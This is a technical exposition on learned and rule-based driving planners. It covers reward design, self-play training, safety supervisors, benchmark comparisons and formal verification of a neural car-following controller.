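Suppose the critic's estimate was 10 points. The car speeds up and receives 1 point, and the critic's new estimate is 12. The advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 2.88, so the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make speeding up more likely after similar observations. If the estimate had fallen to 8, the advantage would have been −1.08 and the algorithm would have made speeding up less likely. Chen and colleagues trained the policy for 2 million steps, or about 20,000 simulated merges.

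Their method trains several automated cars together using one shared network. Each car feeds in only its own observation and chooses its own action. The number of cars can therefore change from one merge to the next, and every car's experience improves the same policy. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines self-play as this arrangement, in which one policy controls all the agents in a scene.

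When several cars are trained together and all receive the group's average reward, the reward does not distinguish a car that drove well from one that drove badly. Chen and colleagues tried this, and in dense traffic the evaluation reward stayed below zero. They then averaged the reward over only each car and its neighbours, which worked much better. With this local average, a car that blocks a merging neighbour still receives a lower reward.

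### Where the computation goes

Training a learned driving policy takes far more computation than running it. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. One training run covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and took just under ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. The finished network has six million parameters, and the same kind of machine can compute 7.4 million decisions a second in large batches. A car that makes ten decisions a second needs a tiny fraction of that capacity.

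A learned planner needs less computation per decision than an optimising planner, which searches at every step. Training does the search in advance and stores the result in the network's weights, so each decision takes one pass through the network.

When the quadratic program in a barrier-function controller has no solution, the solver reports this, and a fallback can take over. A neural network policy has the disadvantage that it always outputs an action, with no comparable warning when the traffic is unlike its training data.

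### The price of a crash

A penalty for collisions makes them expensive, but it does not forbid them. Suppose a bold crossing earns 2 points more than waiting, and a crash costs 1,000. If the crossing adds a crash risk of $p$, its expected advantage is

$$2 - 1000p,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 1 in 500. A policy that maximises its return takes every such crossing. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, a thousand crossings earn 2,000 points and cause one crash on average, for a net gain of 1,000. A penalty of a million moves the threshold to 1 in 500,000, but no finite penalty moves it to zero.

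Discounting weakens the penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every 0.2 s, a crash 10 s later carries only 61 percent of the full penalty. The threshold for a crossing that leads to such a crash is then about 1 in 300.

Rare crashes are also hard to learn from. If a policy makes a risky choice once in each of 20,000 training merges, a crash risk of 1 in 500 per choice produces about 40 crashes. A risk of 1 in 500,000 will most likely produce none, so the algorithm has no crashes to learn from.

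In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a test of published reward functions. They compared three outcomes: the car completes its trip, stays parked, or crashes halfway. For each reward function, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Below that rate, driving has the higher expected return.

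For example, suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 20 points, staying parked earns nothing, and a trip that ends in a crash totals −1,000. Fifty successful trips offset one crash, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the policy crashes less than once every 505 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote a figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. The crash penalty would have to be about 1.7 million points for driving to outscore staying parked only when the policy crashes less often than that.

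Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine reward functions from research on automated driving. Seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where this standard does not apply.

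One practical reason for the low penalties is that a policy crashes constantly early in training, and if crashes are penalised too heavily, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving gets better. That solves the training problem, but the final penalty still determines how much collision risk the policy accepts in exchange for other goals, such as speed. In moderately dense traffic, Chen and colleagues' policy collided in 10 percent of tests with a collision weight of 10 and in none with a weight of 100. Raising the weight to 10,000 lowered the average speed from 24.1 to 23.6 m/s.

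### A merge with a safety supervisor

In a 2023 journal article, Chen and colleagues combined the penalty with a supervisor that checks each action before the car carries it out.

The simulated ramp joined a single through lane, and the merging lane was 100 m long. In the densest setting, four to six automated cars shared the road with three to five human-driven ones, all starting at 25 to 27 m/s. Two standard formulas controlled the human-driven cars, one for acceleration and one for lane changes, with 5 percent random noise added.

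The supervisor first ranks the automated cars by urgency. A car scores 0.5 for being on the ramp, up to 1 more as it nears the ramp's end, and further points for following too closely. For example, a car 80 m along the ramp with a time gap of 1.2 s scores 1.3. A car on the through lane with a gap of 0.6 s scores 0.69, so the supervisor deals with the ramp car first.

The supervisor then predicts the next few steps for that car and its neighbours. It uses the same two formulas to predict what human drivers will do, and assumes that automated cars further down the list will repeat their last action. If two predicted paths come too close, the supervisor replaces the car's action with the one that keeps the largest minimum distance. It fixes that choice and moves on to the next car. With six cars and five actions each, there are 15,625 joint actions, but checking the cars in turn takes at most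 30 evaluations.

The table shows the results for different prediction lengths.

| Steps predicted | Collision rate, medium traffic | Collision rate, dense traffic | Mean speed, dense traffic | Supervisor's computing time, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 7% | 16% | 21.7 m/s | none |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 22.5 m/s | 15 ms |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 22.6 m/s | 23 ms |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 22.7 m/s | 28 ms |
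| 10 | 0% | 3% | 22.5 m/s | 36 ms |
| 14 | 1% | 5% | 21.8 m/s | 50 ms |

Predicting eight steps ahead worked best. With a shorter prediction, the supervisor detects a conflict too late for any action to resolve it, and with a longer one, errors about the human drivers accumulate. The supervisor made traffic safer and slightly faster.

The zero rates come from only about 90 test runs per setting, so the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The supervisor also predicted the simulated human drivers using the same formulas that controlled them, apart from the noise, which is impossible on a real road. It guarantees nothing beyond its prediction horizon, and if every action leads to a collision, it picks the least bad action.

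Chen and colleagues also reported that their planner beat model predictive control, which collided in 40 percent of dense merges. But that controller had hard limits only on acceleration and steering. Collision avoidance was a term in its cost function, so it traded safety against speed much as a reward function does. The result is therefore weak evidence about optimisers that enforce a minimum gap. Three rival learning methods collided in 18 to 52 percent of dense merges, but they ran without a supervisor. It is fairer to compare them with Chen and colleagues' own policy running without one, which collided in 16 percent.

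Later work changed how human drivers were simulated and increased the amount of training. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their lane-change formula ignores the end of the ramp, so simulated human drivers sometimes got stuck there. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) trained a policy for 3 billion steps, 1,500 times as many as Chen and colleagues, and tested it without further training on 512 scenes from recordings of real highway traffic, each with at least one lane change. The policy did better than an earlier self-play method on every measure. Other researchers have replaced the short look-ahead with safety filters backed by proofs.

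### Two planners at one junction

Few studies test an optimising planner and a learned one on the same road. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) tests both at a T-junction without traffic lights in Ulm, Germany. A computer near the junction, called an edge server, can request that a CAV on the main road give up its right of way so that others can cross. Human drivers receive no instructions and follow the normal priority rules.

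The optimising planner searches through lists of priorities, each of which says which of two CAVs goes first. For every list it predicts the whole scene for 15 s and scores the result:

$$e(P) = -1\,\mathrm{s}\cdot|P| + \sum_i \int \frac{v_i(t)}{v_{\max,i}(t)}\,dt.$$

The sum covers all vehicles, $v_{\max,i}$ is the speed limit where vehicle $i$ is driving, and $|P|$ is the number of priorities in the list. A car that drives at half the limit for 10 s contributes 5 s. Each additional priority therefore has to save the vehicles more than a second in total. The planner rejects any plan that depends on what a human driver does. It is also partly learned, with two small neural networks that predict how vehicles accelerate and which gaps drivers accept.

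The learned planner represents the scene as a graph in which each vehicle is a node and an edge joins any two vehicles whose paths may conflict. A graph neural network passes information along the edges and outputs an acceleration for every CAV. A human driver's turn is not known in advance, so the graph keeps an edge for every conflict that driver might cause until the turn becomes clear.

Both planners send each CAV a time window for entering or leaving the conflict zone. The car plans its own motion and checks whether it can safely meet that window.

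The learned planner had no obvious speed advantage over the optimiser. The optimiser replanned five times a second, and a cap of 100 priority lists kept each run well below 200 ms. The learned planner ran once every 2 s. To produce time windows, it runs its policy through a built-in simulation of the crossing, which takes many passes through the network. The longer interval also gives the server time to observe how the CAVs respond before it plans again. A typical run took much less than 2 s, and a timeout stopped any that took longer.

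Klimke and colleagues simulated 480 scenarios with up to eight vehicles, first with only CAVs and then with half the vehicles driven by a learned model of human drivers. The two baselines were traffic with only simulated human drivers and traffic with CAVs that shared sensor data but followed the priority rules.

When all the vehicles were CAVs, both planners changed the crossing order in the vast majority of scenarios. They eliminated most stops on the side road and shortened the median crossing time, but some cars on the main road took slightly longer. The optimiser saved a little more time than the learned planner. Human-only traffic had many more stops than traffic under either planner, because drivers who cannot see round the corner approach slowly.

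When half the vehicles were CAVs, cooperation was possible in only about a third of the scenarios, because a CAV cannot give away a human driver's right of way. Crossing times and stops on the side road still fell, and the optimiser clearly prevented more stops. The true benefit may be larger, because each simulation ended when the first group of vehicles had crossed, so a car on the side road never faced continuous traffic.

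The learned planner did better on the safety measures. The table gives the share of scenarios that crossed a common warning threshold at least once. The braking measure is calculated as if all other vehicles suddenly slowed at 3.4 m/s². The last column counts scenarios in which one car entered the conflict zone less than a second after another had left it.

| Traffic | Planner | Time to collision below 1.5 s | Required braking above 3.4 m/s² | Less than 1 s between cars |
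|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVs only | Optimising | 2.9% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| CAVs only | Learned | 1.7% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| CAVs only | Priority rules | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Half CAVs | Optimising | 4.3% | 12.6% | 26.7% |
| Half CAVs | Learned | 4.0% | 5.0% | 19.6% |
| Half CAVs | Priority rules | 4.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |

This contradicts the usual view that optimisation is safe and learning is not. The optimiser was designed to treat a crossing as safe if one car enters the conflict zone at the instant another leaves it, and nothing in its design makes it leave more room. The learned planner's reward strongly emphasised getting along with human drivers. Klimke and colleagues plan to add a minimum time between cars to the optimiser, which would fix the problem but make it somewhat less efficient. They regard the figures as showing trends only and make no claim about the absolute values.

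The real drives took place at the same junction in public traffic. Roadside cameras, radar and lidar tracked the vehicles, and a 5G network linked the server to three prototype CAVs with a delay of about 15 ms. Safety drivers drove the test cars to the point where the automated system took over. The system stayed engaged in all the runs the study evaluated.

In every run, one CAV drove along the main road with the right of way, a second had to turn left across its path, and a third waited to join from the side road. If the first slowed slightly, the other two could cross at almost the same time. The team drove 5 runs under the priority rules, 12 with the optimiser and 20 with the learned planner.

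With either planner, the two cars that would normally have to wait each saved about 7 s, and the car that gave way rarely lost more than 2 s. The average speed of the three cars rose from below 5 m/s to about 7.5 m/s. The size of the saving is uncertain because there were only five baseline runs and the traffic differed each time, but it is large compared with the loss.

The drives provide much less evidence about safety. Klimke and colleagues did not calculate the criticality measures for them, because the three cars used different motion planners that were not yet tuned to meet the time windows. Neither cooperative planner accounts for pedestrians or cyclists. Still, in these drives a learned planner coordinated real cars among members of the public, whereas the potential-game test took place at Tongji's closed site.

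### Practising against copies

Chen and colleagues' automated cars were trained among drivers that followed fixed formulas. In self-play, the other drivers use the same policy that is being trained, so they improve as training goes on. Gigaflow puts up to 150 road users in each simulated world, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and controls them all with one network.

Gigaflow gives each agent its own randomly chosen reward weights, because training with identical drivers would prepare the policy poorly for mixed traffic. The network receives the agent's weights as an input. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's weights, so the policy has to cope with drivers whose aims it does not know. The Tongji planner handles the same problem by estimating each driver's weights as it drives.

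The trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, over three times the 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for US drivers, but the two numbers do not measure the same thing. The test conditions differed from real traffic because every vehicle ran the Gigaflow policy with weights that put safety first, and the researchers reduced the random disturbances used in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and say that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the policy to it.

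Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried the approach with less computing power in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained on a map of Tartu, using one GPU and networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The policy they studied more closely gathered 57 years of driving experience, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. On test routes in the simulator CARLA, it completed 84 percent of the distance and scored 29 out of 100. Gigaflow completed 97 percent and scored 93.

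Most of the red-light violations resulted from how the reward was defined. The simulator in Tartu penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 violations that the team watched, the car went round the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the Tartu simulator, also penalises a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

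Similarly, the reward had no term for stopping at stop signs, and the policy usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. Of 117 violations, 14 percent were dangerous. An engineer could correct each of these rewards, but only after someone had noticed the behaviour.

Training on more maps reduces at-fault collisions, up to a point. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a 2026 paper, found that policies caused a collision in 42.8 percent of tests after training on 10 maps, 5.8 percent after 1,000 and 3.2 percent after 10,000. With 50,000 maps the rate was 3.8 percent, no better than with 10,000. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to training on 100 maps cut the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 percent.

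*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may drive unpredictably and coordinate badly with people. Collision counts against simulated traffic can miss this weakness, which human data may also address. In self-play, copies of a policy can settle on a convention for who goes first that no human driver shares. This is the problem of two equilibria again, and self-play alone gives no reason to expect the copies to reach the one human drivers use.

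### Learned against rule-based planners

The main shared test for planners is nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real city driving. Its standard set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 15 s each. The surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive version, while a car-following formula controls them in the reactive version. Each scenario is scored from 0 to 100 on a combination of progress, comfort and rule-keeping, and a serious safety violation sets the score to zero (*Mosaic*, 2026).

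PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, was hard to beat for several years. It generates a few candidate paths along the lane, briefly simulates each one and drives the best. As late as March 2026, *RAD-LAD* (2026) reported that many leading learned planners struggled to match PDM-Closed's reliability.

The strongest learned planners have now overtaken PDM-Closed. Gigaflow scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, July 2026) presented the first fully learned policy to lead on both Val14 and InterPlan, a harder set of interactive and unusual situations. The policy learned by self-play on real road maps without human demonstrations, and it has no rule-based planner to fall back on.

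*DriveZero* (2026), a system from the car maker Xiaomi, has the highest scores here. Its driving policy, DriveRL, was trained for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs.

| Planner | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Hard set, non-reactive | Hard set, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human drivers) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
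| DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveRL with search | 95.5 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

The learned policy leads the rule-based one by 2 to 3 points on the standard set and by 14 to 26 points on the hard set. The comparison with the human driver is fair only in non-reactive traffic. In reactive traffic, the simulated cars depart from their recorded behaviour, but the human driver's car repeats its recorded path and cannot respond to them.

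The last row of the table shows the results with planning added back. At each decision, the program samples up to 64 possible actions from the policy, simulates each for five steps and uses the critic to estimate what follows. It departs from the policy's first choice only if another action scores better by a set margin. Planning raised the average over six tests from 93.0 to 93.6.

PDM-Closed is no longer the best rule-based planner. *RAD-LAD* introduces one that beats it by a wide margin, but the Xiaomi comparison does not include the newer planner. Scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the car-following formula with learned drivers that react more realistically. The rule-based planners' scores fell and the learned planners' scores rose, which suggests that the original test favoured the rule-based planners.

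A high score is weak evidence of safety. A planner that scored zero in 50 of the 1,118 scenarios and full marks in the rest would average 95.5, the same as the best result in the table. Val14 also contains less than five hours of driving, while human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not penalise running a red light.

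### From simulator to vehicle

These policies receive information that a real car has to infer. DriveRL gets the exact positions of up to 96 road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights. A policy may also depend on how the simulated car responds to its commands. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives these two dependencies as the reason policies that do well in simulation often fail on real vehicles. Sisask and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when moving policies between simulators. Their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variations in steering and acceleration.

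Learning directly from camera images would solve the first problem, but it takes too much simulated experience. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) therefore trains a teacher policy on the exact traffic state, then trains a second policy to copy the teacher using only images. *DriveZero* uses the same approach, and its camera-only planner scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, another benchmark based on recorded driving, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. For deployment on real roads, the Xiaomi team chose a version of DriveRL trained by self-play, because simulated traffic controlled by formulas does not respond as real drivers do.

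Plus (2026), a company that develops self-driving lorries, also trains its planner by self-play. The planner proposes several trajectories, but a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the lorry follows one.

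## Trying to prove a neural highway controller safe

A learned policy can score best on every benchmark and still fail in a situation the benchmarks don't cover. A proof could rule that out, at least within its model. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) attempted such a proof in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They worked on one of the simplest driving tasks, in which one car follows another in a single lane and a neural network repeatedly chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The task came from a 2025 challenge for formal methods researchers, which supplied a written specification and the simulator highway-env.

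A large class of controllers provably never hits the car ahead, but neither of the two networks trained in the same study belongs to that class.

### Driving written as a program

Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving facts about systems in which software decisions alternate with continuous motion. It describes the car, its controller and the traffic as one program. The program can assign values, pick arbitrary ones, discard any run that fails a test, let positions and speeds follow a differential equation for a while, and repeat any number of times. If $\alpha$ is a program and $\phi$ a property, the formula $[\alpha]\phi$ means that $\phi$ holds after every possible run of $\alpha$.

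Prebet and colleagues explain the logic with a toy car. It is at a distance $p$ from a wall, and its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds. One round of the program is

$$v := *;\quad ?(p+Tv>0);\quad t:=0;\quad \{p'=v,\; t'=1 \;\&\; t\le T\}.$$

The controller picks any velocity, and the test discards those at which the car could reach the wall within $T$ seconds. The car then moves for at most $T$ seconds. At 10 m from the wall with $T$ = 0.5 s, the test allows any velocity above −20 m/s, where negative means towards the wall.

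The proof that $p$ stays positive over any number of rounds uses $p>0$ as an invariant. During a round, the distance changes steadily from $p$ towards $p+Tv$. Both values are positive, so the distance is positive throughout the round and still positive when the next round begins. This proves by induction, without simulation, that the car never hits the wall.

The test in the middle of the program is a control envelope. It permits every action the proof shows to be safe, without choosing among them, so one proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), checks proofs in this logic down to elementary steps.

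### An envelope for following a car

In the highway model, the leading car may change its acceleration at any moment and can brake at up to $b_f$. The follower decides at least once every $T$ seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals, and can always brake at $b_r$ or harder. The model assumes $b_r$ is no larger than $b_f$, which excludes the case in which Koopman and colleagues found the RSS formula unsafe. No car reverses or exceeds a top speed.

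Suppose the follower holds an acceleration $a$ until its next decision and then brakes at $b_r$. It stops short of a leader that brakes as hard as possible if the gap $d$ between them satisfies

$$d \;>\; \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}+\Bigl(1+\frac{a}{b_r}\Bigr)\Bigl(v_rT+\tfrac12aT^2\Bigr),$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of follower and leader. The first two terms compare the stopping distances if both cars brake now. The last term is the extra distance the follower uses up by waiting, and it drops out if the follower already brakes at $b_r$ or harder. If the car would stop before its next decision, the envelope uses its actual stopping distance.

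At full acceleration, this is the RSS distance with $T$ as the response time. The envelope is more permissive than a single distance because each action has its own threshold. The table gives the gap each action needs when the follower drives at 20 m/s, decides every second, and can accelerate at 5 m/s², and the leader can brake at 5 m/s².

| Leader's speed | Follower's assured braking | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
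|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | any gap | 20 m | 45 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 10 m | 30 m | 61 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 30 m | 50 m | 75 m |

With a gap of 30 m and the values in the top row, the follower may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate. If a controller picks an acceleration that fails the test, the envelope makes the follower brake at $b_r$ or harder.

The proof's invariant is the same inequality, with $T$ replaced by the time left until the next decision. As the follower drives, its speed and position change, but the shrinking remaining time offsets these changes, so its predicted stopping point does not move. As in the RSS proof, the leader's earliest possible stopping point never moves backwards. When the remaining time reaches zero, the inequality becomes the condition for braking, so braking is still safe at the next decision. The envelope therefore has recursive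 feasibility, which the plain barrier-function controllers lacked.

The proof assumes that the car starts in a state from which braking would avoid a crash, since otherwise no controller could prevent one. Prebet and colleagues also proved the mirror case, in which the automated car drives ahead and has to accelerate away from a faster car behind. People had to find the invariants, but KeYmaera X checked all eight proofs in the study in about three minutes. The longest proof had some 26,000 elementary steps.

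### From the envelope to the network

An engineer can read a car-following formula to see when the car will brake, but cannot do this with a trained network's weights. Manganaris and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of learned robot policies, along with poor behaviour in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to inputs crafted by an attacker. The specification has to come from outside the network, and here the envelope provides it.

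The network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others. It outputs a score for each of three actions, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller of this form stays within the envelope if it passes the same tests. They then used ModelPlex, the tool behind Strauss and Mitsch's runtime monitor, to turn the envelope into an arithmetic formula relating the network's inputs to its outputs.

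Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, had shown how to use such a formula before the car drives. A verifier checks whether any state that satisfies the invariant leads the network to an action that the formula forbids. For the toy car, it checks that the network's velocity satisfies $p+Tv>0$ whenever $p>0$. For the highway, it checks that the gap always exceeds the threshold of the highest-scoring action. If no state fails, the safety proof also applies to the network, for unlimited time.

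This division of labour avoids two problems. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including the network in a proof for unlimited time usually makes the analysis infeasible. Closed-loop tools instead follow the network and the car together, step by step, and compute a set that contains every state they could reach. Each step makes the set a little too large, and these errors build up, so the guarantee covers seconds at most. Teuber and colleagues point out that the safety of a cruise controller should not depend on the length of the trip. With the envelope, the theorem prover handles motion and time, and the network verifier only has to examine one decision.

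Teuber and colleagues used the method to prove that a neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions is safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. For other scenarios, they listed the regions where it is unsafe.

The highway condition needs one more assumption, because the network's input also includes the cars further ahead. Prebet and colleagues assume that each of those cars drives faster than the car behind it, so that the leader is not at risk of hitting the car in front of it.

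### How a verifier searches a network

Each neuron in this type of network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are "on", meaning their sums are positive, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. The difficulty is that 32 neurons can have up to $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, on-off patterns, and each additional neuron doubles that limit.

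Verifiers avoid going through the patterns one by one. They compute bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs, and split the region only if the bounds are too loose to settle the question. Take the small function

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so a crude bound puts $f$ between −1 and 2. If the requirement is that $f$ never exceeds 1.5, this settles nothing. Now split the range at 1. Below 1, the second neuron is off and $f(x)=x$, which is at most 1. Above 1, both neurons are on and $f(x)=x-(x-1)=1$. Two cheap checks prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs.

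In a larger network, the bounds loosen from layer to layer and the splits multiply, so the computation required can grow exponentially with network size. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced their second network to two layers of 16 neurons. With five numbers for each of five cars as input, that network has about 740 weights, compared with six million in the Gigaflow policy.

The highway condition is harder to verify because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool first replaces the nonlinear terms with linear bounds, so that a standard verifier can do most of the checking. Where the approximation is inconclusive, the tool checks the exact condition. It can also list every region of inputs in which the network violates the condition.

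### The first network

The first network failed verification. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions, each a set of traffic states in which the network's action falls outside the envelope.

A counterexample does not always lead to a crash. The network may hold its speed when the gap is too short, but the leader may never brake. Prebet and colleagues therefore started simulations from a representative state in each region. In the default simulator they found 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They found 3,593 crashes when they made the leader brake hard.

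The network had driven flawlessly in its training simulator, where a car-following formula controls the other cars. The formula rarely makes them brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The car also always had full braking power in training, whereas the specification allows for weaker braking. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator's starting positions covered too few of the permitted states.

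They then tested the network in 1,000 random runs in which the lead vehicle braked hard and the following vehicle had only its assured braking. Every run began in a state from which braking would avoid a collision, but under the network's control the vehicles collided in 996 runs.

The same envelope can also restrict the network's actions while it drives. One version used a monitor that replaced any forbidden action with braking, and another used a shield that picked the permitted action the network rated highest. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs, and both raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. The shield left the network slightly more freedom, since the shielded car held its speed in 6.3 percent of steps and the monitored car never did.

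A proof supports these two zeros, within limits. The monitor was an ordinary Python program, although a verified translation into machine code exists for such monitors. The shield should also have checked that the other car was behaving as the model assumes, but the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off most of the time. So Prebet and colleagues checked only that the current state satisfied the invariant.

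### A thousand runs without a crash

Prebet and colleagues changed the training for the second network. They drew 80 percent of the starting states from those that satisfy the invariant, and gave each surrounding car a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop in every decision round. A car therefore had an 80 percent chance of braking hard at least once in ten rounds. They also made the task easier by giving the follower the same assured braking as the leader, 5 m/s².

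The new network solved the problem by the usual standards of reinforcement learning. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking lead vehicle, and its average reward of 16.1 almost matched that of the shielded network.

Verification took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default simulator and 8,713 when the lead car braked. These totals are not comparable with those for the first network, because this check covered traffic with up to five cars instead of two, and the number of regions depends partly on how the verifier divides the inputs. The results still show that the network is not safe throughout the invariant.

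The clean test and the thousands of crashes are compatible. If each run has an independent probability $q$ of ending in a crash, the probability of 1,000 runs without one is

$$(1-q)^{1000}.$$

If the true crash rate $q$ is 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no crashes in 1,000 runs is still 37 percent. It falls to 5 percent when $q$ is 0.3 percent. Zero crashes in 1,000 runs therefore shows only that the crash rate is below about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. A driver who had a car brake hard in front of them once a week, and crashed 0.3 percent of the time, would have a collision about every six years.

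A simulator could deliver the roughly three million crash-free runs needed to support a crash rate below one in a million, but the result would still not apply to situations that the sampling leaves out. The 1,000 runs started from random states drawn in one particular way, with fewer cars on the road than usual. The verifier's crashes started from states selected because the network's output there is wrong. Random sampling may almost never produce such states, but a change in traffic could make them common.

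The invariant includes every state from which braking would still work, even those a cautious network would not drive into. These states matter on a real highway because another car can cut in and create a short gap in a second. If the car and its leader were alone in one lane, they might never arise.

The counterexamples could also help improve the network. Mitsch proposes using them to guide retraining and adding the formal model's safety margin to the reward, so that the policy learns that an action is dangerous without crashing first. Prebet and colleagues changed the training distribution but did not train on the states the verifier had found, so their result leaves open whether a network this small can learn to stay within the envelope.

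### Model, simulator and road

Braking can work differently in the proof, the simulator and a real car. According to the challenge's specification, the brake action always slows a moving car. The networks supplied with the challenge used a different simulator setting, in which the action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the brake action lowers the target to 15 m/s, and the car speeds up.

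A proof about the written specification does not apply to those networks. Prebet and colleagues noticed the mismatch by examining the networks manually, then trained their own with direct control of the acceleration. This setting can also be misconfigured, because the simulator expects a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If a programmer supplies a list of actions instead, it uses the first two entries as the range without warning.

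The second network's crashes exposed another difference. In 181 of the default simulations and 40 of those with a braking leader, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator approximates motion in short steps using Euler's method, which in its simplest form keeps the speed constant within each step. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, but the simulated car needs 41 m with ten steps a second and 40.1 m with 100. If an obstacle is 40.5 m away, the simulation with ten steps a second produces a false crash. Finer steps removed these false crashes, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

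The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range, and the shield had to allow for them. Prebet and colleagues call these problems the model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the better-known gap between simulation and reality. They had a written document to justify treating the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong. Many projects have no such document, so nobody can say which of the two needs fixing.

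A real car also differs from the model. In the model, acceleration changes as soon as the controller decides, but real brakes take time to build up force. At 20 m/s, a car travels 4 m during a 0.2 s delay. An engineer can include this delay in $T$, but only after measuring it. Mitsch suggests comparing the safety margins a controller keeps in simulation with those it keeps on the road. A systematic difference would be a warning that the simulation does not match the road, even before anything goes wrong.

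### What network verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved since Prebet and colleagues' study. An annual competition tests them on shared problems, each with a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven teams and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

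One new set of problems concerned a network for adaptive cruise control with nonlinear conditions, a type of problem that had needed a special tool in 2025. The winner solved all 50 problems within a limit of about 100 seconds each, proving 34 and finding counterexamples for 16, and two other tools solved 49. Until 2026, the standard language for stating such problems could not express nonlinear conditions. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the old version did not precisely define what its statements meant.

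The table shows the winner's results on five other sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
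| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

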